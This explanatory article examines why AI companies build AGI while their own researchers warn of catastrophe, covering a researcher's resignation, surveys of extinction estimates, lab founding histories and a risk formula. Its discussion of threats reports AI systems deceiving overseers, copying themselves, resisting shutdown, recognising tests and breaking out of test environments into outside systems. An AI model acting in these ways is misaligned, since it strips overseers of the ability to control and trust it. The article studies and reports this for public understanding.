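# Why AI companies pursue artificial general intelligence while their own researchers warn against it

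## What are the companies trying to build, and what do their researchers fear?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual or economically valuable work. Several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are trying to build it, and some of the people building it think it could end in catastrophe. In September 2026, a researcher at Anthropic publicly resigned over this risk, and colleagues who were staying agreed with much of what he wrote.

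Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old Briton with a mathematics degree, announced on X on 8 September that he was leaving the AI industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then, for four months, Anthropic, working on pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training a model, in which developers feed it very large amounts of text, images and code. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026). He expected systems that could soon "hack anything" and acquire real power and resources (Fortune, 2026). He added that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that some executives who choose measured words for the press admit to fear in private, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*.

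Coxon worried that people under pressure to race would later cut corners and skip steps in oversight. He did not allege any particular breach, and he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He thought the safety work at both companies was inadequate to the pressure around it, but he did not call it fake, as The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* notes.

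He also contrasted his two employers, writing that many staff at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while those at Anthropic understand the stakes well but race anyway because they think nobody else will act responsibly. His description of OpenAI doesn't fit everyone there, including its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Two days before Coxon resigned, Pachocki published an essay arguing that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026) reported that Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put the risk of extinction within a decade at 70% without stronger regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Coxon's impression of OpenAI's staff still carries some weight, because he knew the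 company for much longer than he knew Anthropic.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. (Alignment means making an AI system reliably act as its developers and users intend.) "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote, and he estimated the chance at over 10% within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people in virtually every field) and was not clearly on track to find one.

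After many readers took this as a judgment of the chatbots they already use, Hubinger clarified in a follow-up, reproduced by Financial Express (2026), that he thinks the risk from present models is low and that he worries about superintelligence arising when AI systems improve themselves. The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message* (2026) reports that Anthropic had also rated the risk low in its August 2026 Risk Report, partly because the models it covered probably lacked strong enough abilities. The 10% therefore concerns systems that do not exist yet, and it cannot be derived from tests on current models. It is Hubinger's personal estimate, as The Next Web cautioned, not a company forecast or a measurement.

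Samuel Marks, who leads oversight research at Anthropic, gave a longer answer in a personal capacity. He wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, possibly within a few years, and that concern rises with seniority. He gave no figures for the claim about seniority, so it is best taken as an insider's impression.

More senior people than Coxon had issued similar warnings before. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet when so many* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023, and Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024. This time, current employees agreed publicly. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, praised Coxon's courage but called predictions of armageddon irresponsible,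 according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*.

### What the companies say they are building

OpenAI's 2018 Charter gave the best-known definition of AGI, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The company said it would try to "directly build safe and beneficial AGI", but would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others do so. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* defines AGI more loosely, as systems "generally smarter than humans". Google DeepMind researchers, in a 2023 paper summarised by Financial Express, put less weight on economic value and more on whether a system surpasses people at useful work or at learning new skills from little data.

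The definitions measure different things. A system could do most paid desk work better than the people now doing it, but need thousands of examples to learn an unfamiliar task that a person picks up in an afternoon. It might well pass OpenAI's test, depending on how much physical work counts, but it would fail a test of learning from little data. Whether a company has already built AGI therefore depends on the definition. When OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". Someone with a stricter definition could reasonably say that era had not yet begun.

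OpenAI has lately put less emphasis on the term. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the principles that its chief executive, Sam Altman, published in April 2026 deal less with a future AGI and more with present political questions than the Charter did. But OpenAI still has the goal. In those principles it refers to "other AGI efforts" alongside its own, and expects periods when it will have to work with governments and rivals to solve serious safety problems before going further. At Google DeepMind, the goal appears in the job title of Shane Legg, a co-founder and the company's Chief AGI Scientist.

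In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes the system he expects. It would complete tasks lasting hours, days or weeks without supervision, as a capable employee would. It would have no body, but could operate tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. The computing power used to train it could afterwards run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The number of copies matters most for the fears described below, because a million such systems would be something new even if each were no cleverer than a good scientist.

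### Alignment and self-improvement

An ordinary program follows instructions that somebody wrote, but developers shape a large AI model's behaviour by training it, observing what it does and training it further. Will DePue, who worked with Coxon at OpenAI, said that Coxon was "building the brain" and that someone else then trained it to behave. According to Marks, researchers can nudge models towards better behaviour but have no method that robustly aligns them.

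When alignment fails in present models, people can usually still notice and intervene. Hubinger worries about what happens after recursive self-improvement begins, when AI systems build more capable successors, which then do the same. OpenAI already expects AI doing AI research to become the main factor in the pace of progress within the next few years, and on 6 September it announced that it had built what it calls an "automated research intern".

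Self-improvement is also the closest thing the companies have to a solution. Marks wrote that the plan, insofar as there is one, is to make AI systems good enough at alignment training that they can align their successors better than people can align today's models. OpenAI similarly argues that alignment is a hard research problem, so its researchers will need AI help to make fast progress.

The plan requires each generation to be aligned well enough to be trusted with the next, and people to be able to tell whether it is. If developers miss a flaw in a model that then helps to train a more capable successor, the flaw may carry over into a system whose work is harder to check. Tests may miss such flaws. Coxon told Axios that models now routinely recognise when they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Axios' *AI's extinction debate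 breaks containment* reported that Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board that same week, expects that building superintelligence without more robust alignment would mean permanently losing control of it, and that most people could then die.

### The different fears

People in the field use "p(doom)" as shorthand for their best guess at the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, but their estimates can refer to different outcomes. Hubinger's 10% was for the death of all humans within ten years. Amodei's often-quoted 25% was for things going "really, really badly", which could include outcomes that most people survive. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs and a long-standing sceptic, regards any such figure as a wild guess and thinks AI doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

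Coxon, Hubinger and Marks mainly fear that humans will lose control of AI. In the usual scenario, an AI system pursues something its developers did not intend, deceives the people overseeing it, copies itself to other machines and resists attempts to shut it down. Dean Ball, who heads OpenAI's work on "strategic futures", has described a slower version, in which AI agents earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks until they resemble companies that nobody runs. Axios noted that for any of this to happen, AI would have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions and evading oversight. The 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. But in 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and into outside companies' systems, which no one had asked them to do.

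The fear about misuse is that AI will give a small group the skill to design a biological weapon or cripple a country's infrastructure. Better alignment alone would not remove this risk and could make it worse, because a model that faithfully does what its user intends would also do so for an attacker. Reducing that risk requires other measures, such as controls on who gets access and safeguards that make a model refuse harmful requests.

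A third worry is concentration of power. If Amodei's description is roughly right, whoever directs those millions of copies has a workforce that no government or company has had before. Coxon was objecting to who decides, as well as to the risk, when he said that such a gamble "should not be launched from a private company's Slack". Governments also worry about rival countries gaining this power. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said on the day Coxon resigned that if China pulled ahead in AI, "nothing else matters". The same person can fear both losing control of AI, which is a reason to want everyone to slow down, and what a rival would do with it, which is a reason to want their own side to hurry.

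Some harms do not require AGI, and Americans were becoming more negative about AI because of them well before most had heard of p(doom). Companies including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon have attributed layoffs to a shift towards AI, though they may have had other reasons. Data centres have also become unpopular. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey that Lichtenberg cites, 64% of respondents thought building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about higher electricity rates.

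### Who is giving the warning

News reports on "AI insiders" tend to group together people with quite different jobs. Executives such as Altman and Amodei set the goals, raise the money and decide what to release. Capability researchers make the models more powerful. Safety researchers study how the models go wrong and try to prevent it.

Hubinger and Marks do safety research, and Marks says he does it in the hope of making extinction less likely. People who already take that risk seriously are more likely to choose such work, so a safety team's opinions are a poor guide to what the rest of a company thinks. Coxon is more unusual because he spent nearly his whole career on capabilities and moved to safety research only a week before he resigned. DePue remembered him as a "normal researcher" with typical concerns. Coxon had kept working on pretraining even after a friend argued that it was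 dangerous for the world and urged him to stop.

The companies' leaders and researchers overlap. Pachocki is both a researcher and one of OpenAI's leaders, and he, Amodei and Legg all signed a July 2026 letter that asked the US government to support tools for deliberately limiting the pace of AI development. OpenAI has also called it a "false dichotomy" to discuss safety and capabilities separately, saying that its best safety work came from its most capable models. This is partly right, because nobody can study how a model fails before someone has built it. But by that reasoning almost any capability work can count as safety work, which makes it hard to say what a company would have to stop doing if it took its own warnings seriously.

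Marks said developers continue despite the risk because of commercial incentives and because they believe they are racing against less responsible developers who would abuse the technology or build it less safely. Both reasons apply differently to a chief executive, a pretraining researcher and someone who took the job to make AI safer, so each would have to give their own answer to the question Coxon raised in his thread: "if they truly believe this, why are they still building it?"

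## How many of the people who build AI think it could be catastrophic?

Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone, but nobody has counted how many of them do. In surveys of researchers who publish at the main AI conferences, about half of respondents give at least a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction or something comparably bad. There is much less evidence about staff at frontier companies, the ones that train the most capable models, and it consists of signatures, interviews and insiders' impressions.

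### The AI Impacts surveys

The best-known surveys come from AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, where Katja Grace has led four since 2016. She collected answers for the latest survey in December 2024, but the results were not published until September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at five leading conferences or in one journal. It received 2,052 replies, about 10%, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

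Respondents estimated the chance that future AI development would cause human extinction or a similarly lasting and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question combined, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the answers were 1% or lower, and concludes that the field can't agree on anything. The spread of answers supports that conclusion, though even 1% would be an extraordinary risk for an industry to take with everyone's lives.

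The earlier editions produced lower medians. In 2022, about 700 people from two venues took part, and the median respondent gave a 5% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome such as human extinction. For the 2023 edition, AI Impacts recruited from six venues and got 2,778 participants, 15% of those it reached. The best-known question in that edition was about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 researchers who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

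The median doubled between 2023 and 2024, but this probably makes the change look bigger than it was. The median reaches 10% once half the respondents answer 10% or more. In 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart found that between 38% and 51% did so, depending on how they asked. By the end of 2024 the figure was 51%. If many people choose round numbers, a fairly small shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%. The mean rose by only about two percentage points.

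### Why the mean is so much higher than the median

Suppose eleven researchers give these estimates: 0%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20%, 40% and 80%. The median is the middle estimate, 5%. The estimates add up to 179, so the mean is 16.3%, almost exactly the 2023 result.

The two most worried researchers contribute 120 of those 179 points. If the most worried researcher had said 20% instead of 80%, the mean would fall to 10.8% and the median would not change. Nobody can answer below zero, but a few people answer far above everyone else, which pulls the mean well above what a typical respondent believes.

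The median better describes a typical respondent, but it doesn't show how many respondents are more worried. In this example the median is 5%, yet five of the eleven respondents, or 45%, gave at least 10%. The share of people above some threshold is often more useful than either kind of average.

### What the percentages refer to

Respondents' estimates included futures in which people survive but permanently lose control of what happens to them, although people often describe the result as only a chance of death. For example, in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher described the median as "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superintelligence built with current methods to go catastrophically wrong. The 2023 question also had no deadline, so its results can't be compared directly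 with Hubinger's ten-year estimate.

The time periods for individual estimates can also be missing or inconsistent. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50% without giving a period, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). The same essay gives the period for Marcus Williams's 70% estimate as three years, whereas Free Press Journal gave it as a decade.

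The meaning of "catastrophic" also varies. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on 272 experts who answered three rounds of questions in late 2025. They judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. But the examples of a catastrophe included financial losses of over $100 billion, which a severe cyberattack could cause without killing anyone.

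Small changes in wording can also change the answers a lot. In the latest AI Impacts survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. Portfolio notes that the survey team could not fully explain the 56-year gap. Researchers' forecasts about their own field depend heavily on phrasing, so there is little reason to treat their estimates of extinction as precise. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) reports that Hinton told the BBC a 10% chance within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", but added that "nobody knows how to estimate it".

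A researcher who gives extinction a 10% chance can still worry more about other risks. In the latest survey, 83% said that AI making it easier to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% said the same of a powerful AI with badly set goals. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, mentioned in Portfolio, only 3% named existential risk (human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe) as their main concern.

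The respondents also disagreed on whether to slow down. Asked which global pace of development would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster pace than the current one, 34% a slower pace and 29% the current pace. A much larger share, 72%, supported more safety research.

These answers predate the incidents and resignations of 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes a newer poll, in which the publication Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers in early October. About 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% found it somewhat plausible. Almost half still expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good. We can't tell from this poll whether researchers have become more worried since 2024, because it is too small and its question is too different.

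The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of an AI catastrophe before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors at Chalmers University put the risk at 60–80%, some respondents called the evidence for such a catastrophe very weak, and others said too little is known to give a number.

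### Who gets asked, and who answers

A survey can mislead because of whom it reaches (selection bias) or because those who reply differ from those who don't (non-response bias). *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports an extreme case of selection, in which people who had come to an event at Harvard about AI and existential risk answered nearly the same question. Before the event began, their mean estimate was 50.5%, about three times that of the AI researchers in 2023. The question was worded slightly differently and asked more than two years later, but the authors think part of the gap came from who chose to attend.

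AI Impacts avoids this problem by inviting authors regardless of their views, but it can't make them answer. A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that researchers who don't worry about AI may never have opened the invitation. Nine in ten people invited to the latest survey didn't answer, so a difference in who replies could change the result a great deal. If researchers who would give at least a 10% chance of catastrophe were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, the 51% among respondents would correspond to only 34% among everyone invited. If they were half as likely to reply, the figure for everyone invited would be 68%.

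In 2023, AI Impacts offered participants a gift card, a prepaid card or a charity donation, which gave people with no interest in the subject some reason to take part. Grace argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that critics underestimate how robust the method is because of misunderstandings. The assumed twofold difference is only an illustration, and even if it were correct, a third of published researchers would see at least a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe.

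### What separates the worried from the unworried

The AI Impacts figures show how far researchers disagree but explain little about why. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) used a survey to try to find out. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 responded. Of these, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 42% agreed that AGI, which Field defined as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, is too far away to be worth worrying about.

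Those two figures add up to more than 100%, so if the same people answered both questions, at least 19% agreed with both. They may have been thinking of catastrophes that don't require AGI, or they may think someone in the field should worry without feeling the need to worry themselves. Agreeing that researchers "should be concerned" also commits a respondent to very little, so the 77% is weak evidence that these people expect a catastrophe.

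Field compared safety researchers, academics and people working in industry. The last three columns give each group's average on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | All who agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
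| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing machine-learning paradigms can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |

Academics and industry staff gave similar answers, while safety researchers answered differently from both. The groups differed only modestly over whether advanced systems would develop a drive to preserve themselves. They differed much more over whether people could simply switch off a misbehaving system and whether today's methods lead to AGI. Someone who thinks that AGI needs a breakthrough nobody has made yet, and that people will be able to switch it off, has little reason to worry about current research.

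These comparisons rest on very few people. The published averages are consistent with groups of seven safety researchers and fourteen people from industry, so replacing two or three respondents could have noticeably changed the industry figures. Most of the safety researchers had also been through the same fellowship programme in Cambridge, which Field belonged to.

Field also asked how well respondents knew certain ideas. One was instrumental convergence, the claim that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. This claim is central to the argument that AI could escape human control, yet 63% of respondents had never heard of it or knew only the name, and 33% knew equally little about the alignment problem. The least worried respondents tended to know these ideas least, and Field concludes that safety advocates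 should start by explaining the basic ideas.

Learning the arguments may make people worry, but a survey taken at one moment can't show that it does. People who already find the danger plausible are more likely to read about it, and researchers who think the subject is speculation have no reason to learn its vocabulary. The most worried respondents, for their part, knew slightly less than others about practical machine learning.

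### The missing survey

None of these surveys sampled the staff of frontier companies directly. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts' researchers think the latest edition of their survey probably under-represents such staff, because frontier companies now publish less at the conferences used to build its sample. Field's "industry" group could include an engineer at almost any business that uses machine learning. Economists have polled AI company employees about growth and jobs, so surveying them is feasible, but no public poll appears to have asked a representative sample of them about catastrophe. OpenAI or Anthropic could settle much of the question by polling its own staff anonymously and publishing the result.

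Palisade Research, a non-profit, recorded interviews with 22 people and has published 12 of them, all with current or former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more and called that an absurdly high number, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Palisade acknowledges that it found people through its own contacts, that those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and that safety teams are over-represented. The interviews show that some insiders hold these views, but not how common the views are at their companies.

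The largest number from inside the industry is the 1,171 employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 letter warning that AI development could outrun people's ability to understand or control it. Calculating the share of employees who agree would require knowing how many saw the letter and how many agreed but didn't sign. A signature is also weaker evidence of someone's beliefs than it seems, as two MIT students found when they asked the signatories of an earlier letter why they had signed.

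That letter, which the Future of Life Institute published in March 2023, asked companies to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for six months. It stressed the danger of losing control of "ever more powerful digital minds". For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 of the earliest signatories, heard back from 37 and interviewed 21 of them. Most did not expect the apocalypse the letter described, and almost none had much hope of a six-month pause. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed although he "disagreed with almost every line", and another signatory hadn't read the whole text.

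Some of the interviewees feared irreversible harm. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in Johannesburg, thought there might be only one chance to get certain systems right. Others were more concerned about misinformation, job losses, unhealthy attachment to chatbots or a few companies gaining too much power. Several mainly wanted to alert regulators, and Peter Reiner, who studies neuroethics, thought the letter would give companies a justification for being cautious. The interviewees were mostly academics, and the paper was written for a university course and not peer reviewed, so it can't show why frontier staff signed anything three years later. But it is a good reason not to assume that all 1,171 people who signed expect a catastrophe.

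There are only impressions of what employees who sign no public statements believe. In an online discussion about why responsible people might work for irresponsible companies, an OpenAI employee argued that most staff have no strong beliefs about where the technology is heading. This seemed normal to the employee, since the average Amazon employee probably has no firm opinion on delivery drones either. The employee added that OpenAI had roughly doubled in size every year, which makes a shared outlook hard to maintain. Others in the discussion found the comparison strange because delivery drones don't threaten their designers' lives.

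The employee's account fits Coxon's view that many at OpenAI have not absorbed the stakes, though both were generalising from the colleagues they happened to know. It also suggests why the share of worried staff could differ between companies that use similar technology. The employee says that many people who worry about existential risk refuse to join OpenAI, and that some who do join leave because of the stress. If they go to Anthropic instead, its staff will be more worried than OpenAI's even if nobody at either company changes their mind.

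Even an accurate count of the worried people would not show how much influence they have. Marks's impression that concern rises with seniority may partly reflect his own job, since worried executives have more reason than others to talk to the person who leads oversight research. If he is right, an ordinary staff poll would miss the most important concern, because the handful of people who decide what to build and when to release it would barely affect the result in a company of several thousand.

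## Why did people who feared AGI found companies to build it, and is their argument sound?

Several leaders of AI companies were worried about AI before they had companies to run. OpenAI's founders reasoned that somebody would build AGI anyway and that it would be better if Google didn't do it. Some of their colleagues later left to found Anthropic for similar reasons. The argument can be sound, but only if the benefit of a new company's caution outweighs the harm it does by speeding up AI development.

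### DeepMind

Shane Legg co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010. The following year, he told the website LessWrong that AI was the "number 1 risk for this century". NZEdge's *Computers Number One Risk to Humanity Says NZ Scientist* reported the remark when Google bought the company. Legg put the chance of human extinction within a year or so of human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that nobody had a good estimate. He also gave even odds of human-level AI by 2028, and later told TIME that he had first made that forecast years earlier.

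The interviewer asked whether researchers should work out how to make AI safe before trying to build AGI. Legg saw a chicken-and-egg problem because nobody yet agreed on what intelligence was or how a human-level system would work, and he expected abstract safety analysis to be shaky. One reader objected that people can study a design and check that it is safe without building it. Shortly before DeepMind began, Legg had suggested that a parent organisation could fund several AGI teams and develop general safety ideas in the background. Once one team made serious progress, the focus would shift to making its design as safe as possible.

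Legg also warned that by the time most researchers started to worry, large companies or governments might be panicking in secret, which could lead to an arms race. Google bought DeepMind in early 2014 for about $500 million and, according to NZEdge, agreed to set up an AI safety and ethics review board as part of the deal. The sale alarmed others who shared Legg's fears, because one of the world's richest companies now owned the leading AGI project.

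### OpenAI

In his 2015 blog post *Machine intelligence, part 1*, Sam Altman, who was then running the start-up investor Y Combinator, called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought such a system might wipe people out without hating them, while pursuing some other goal, much as people wash bacteria off their hands. In the second part he asked governments to monitor AI projects, require safeguards and fund safety research. He doubted that a little regulation would make American companies lose their lead. He thanked several people for reading drafts, "especially Dario", meaning Dario Amodei.

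A few months later Altman told a conference that AI would probably end the world, "but in the meantime, there'll be great companies" (Galef, 2015, *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'*). He was already planning an AI company himself. On 25 May 2015 he wrote to Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". In that case, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, which collects founders' emails made public through later litigation between the two men.

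Altman suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", with a nonprofit holding the technology on the world's behalf. By June he had described the mission as creating "the first general AI" and using it to empower individuals. He wanted a board of five, including himself, Musk and Bill Gates, to decide how to use it for the good of the world whenever that wasn't obvious. He still supported regulation, but proposed delaying a public letter about it until the project had started. Emails published by OpenAI show that in November he planned bylaws requiring the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity.

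Musk's distrust was more personal. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In September 2017, during negotiations over a for-profit company, his OpenAI co-founders Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman raised a similar worry about him, writing that the proposed structure could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They agreed with him that Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, might create an AGI dictatorship, so they thought it a bad idea to let Musk become a dictator if he chose to. In the same message they asked Altman, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?"

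Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough. He left OpenAI's board in February 2018 and now leads a competitor, xAI. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* notes that DeepMind hadn't welcomed competition from OpenAI. On the day OpenAI launched, Altman wrote that he had just heard DeepMind planned to make OpenAI's staff "massive counteroffers" to kill the project.

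### Anthropic

Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), members of the group had shown in 2019 that language models improve predictably with more computing power and data, and had led the training of GPT-3.

*Core views* is Anthropic's main early statement of why it exists, but it doesn't explain the break with OpenAI. It comes closest when it says that safety research on the most capable models requires an institution that can "both work with large models and prioritize safety". OpenAI could clearly work with large models, so the founders' decision to build a separate company suggests they doubted it would prioritize safety, though they never say so there.

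They do explain in detail why they wanted frontier models. They thought the most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. They also wanted to see how safety changes as models grow. If large models proved very dangerous, they expected to need such models to demonstrate it. They thought renting access would not be enough for a safety group, because studying a model's internal workings or retraining it requires having the model in-house. Legg made a less developed version of this argument in 2011.

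Altman distrusted Google, Musk distrusted Hassabis, Sutskever and Brockman distrusted Musk and Altman, and a group of OpenAI researchers then started a competitor. Coxon came to distrust both OpenAI and Anthropic, but he didn't found a company.

### The argument, premise by premise

*Labs should be explicit about why they are building AGI*, a forum post from 2023, lists reasons that could make it sensible to build something so dangerous. One is that a less careful company, or China, would otherwise get there first, and another is that researchers need large models to learn how to align larger ones. Together with the founders' own statements, these give an argument with four premises:

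1. Somebody will build AGI whether or not we do.
2. The size of the risk depends on who builds it and how.
3. We would be more careful than whoever would otherwise lead.
4. Only a company at the frontier can do the necessary research and influence how others behave.

The second premise is the easiest to accept. A company that tests a model thoroughly and withholds it when something looks wrong surely runs less risk than one that does neither, unless alignment is so easy or so hard that care makes no difference.

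The fourth is weaker than it was in 2021, when an outsider had little chance of studying a frontier model closely. In September 2026, Amodei proposed that companies admit independent evaluators and give them the same kind of access as employees. If companies did this, people who don't build frontier models could do some of the research that Anthropic's founders thought required their own company.

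Even if all four premises are true, founding a company could make things worse. A new company hires researchers, raises money and publishes results, and its rivals respond, so AGI may arrive sooner, leaving less time to learn how to control it. The founders knew this, and *Core views* commits Anthropic to making "every effort" to avoid accelerating dangerous technology and says that the company generally doesn't publish research that would make models more capable. But the conclusion requires a fifth premise, that the good the company does outweighs the harm from acceleration.

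### When a new company lowers the risk

A short formula makes the missing premise precise. Let r_o be the probability of catastrophe if some other company leads, and r_c the probability if a careful company leads. Suppose that a careful company would lead with probability p even if nobody founded the new one. The total risk is then:

(1 − p)r_o + p·r_c

The new company raises the chance of a careful leader by q. It also adds a risk a by speeding up the field, and removes a risk s by spreading better practices to its rivals. The total becomes:

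(1 − p − q)r_o + (p + q)r_c + a − s

Subtracting one total from the other eliminates p. The new company lowers the total risk only if:

**q(r_o − r_c) + s > a**

For example, suppose the risk is 15% under a careful leader and 25% under any other, and no careful leader would emerge without a new company. If that company has a 20% chance of leading, it reduces the total risk from 25% to 23% (0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.23). But if it also adds three percentage points by speeding up the field, the total rises to 26%, slightly higher than if the company had never been founded.

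None of the figures below is an estimate of the real risks. They show how easily the answer changes.

| Assumption | q | r_o | r_c | s | a | Change in total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No side effects | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | −2 points |
| The company accelerates the field | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.03 | +1 point |
| Its practices also spread | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.03 | −1 point |
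| It is also only half as careful as it thinks | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0 |

The gain from leading is small because the company probably won't lead. Even if it could make AGI with no risk, a 20% chance of leading would be worth only five points here. But the acceleration happens whether or not the company leads.

The answer also depends on how hard alignment is. *Core views* describes three scenarios, in which making advanced AI safe is easy, difficult but feasible, or essentially impossible. If it is easy, every company's risk is low and a careful leader changes little. A careful leader also changes little if it is impossible, because every company's risk is high. With r_o at 0.90 and r_c at 0.88, for example, a 20% chance of leading lowers the risk by less than half a percentage point, which almost any acceleration would outweigh. Anthropic says its role in that case would be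 to gather the evidence and warn others. The case for a careful company leading is strongest in the middle scenario, where the company's skill could decide the outcome.

The formula leaves out some effects that could matter. If OpenAI became less careful after losing a group of people who cared about safety, r_o would rise. In the first example, an increase from 0.25 to 0.27 would bring the total to 24.6%, erasing nearly all the benefit even without counting the acceleration. Competition might also make the careful company less careful over time, which would raise r_c.

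Acceleration is the hardest term to estimate because it requires knowing what would have happened otherwise. For example, people who worried about AI led the GPT-3 project, partly because they thought systems that could read and write would make it easier to experiment with teaching AI about human values. The result helped convince them that rapid progress would continue, and it almost certainly interested their competitors. Google or another company might have found the same thing within a year, in which case the project sped up progress by a year at most. Even a year could matter a great deal if it came just before AGI.

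OpenAI was founded to stop Google from winning the race to AGI, but in 2018 one of its co-founders warned that it might be helping Google instead. Andrej Karpathy, who had moved to Tesla, wrote to fellow co-founder Elon Musk that OpenAI couldn't match Google's spending. If it kept publishing its research anyway, he wrote, it might be "making things worse", because Google could easily copy any advance and use it at a larger scale.

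### Amodei's race to the top

Amodei's defence of Anthropic mostly concerns s, the benefit of better practices spreading. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he believes the choices of developers and governments determine the size of the risk, and he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He believes Anthropic can lower the risk across the industry by making good choices that others copy, which he calls a race to the top.

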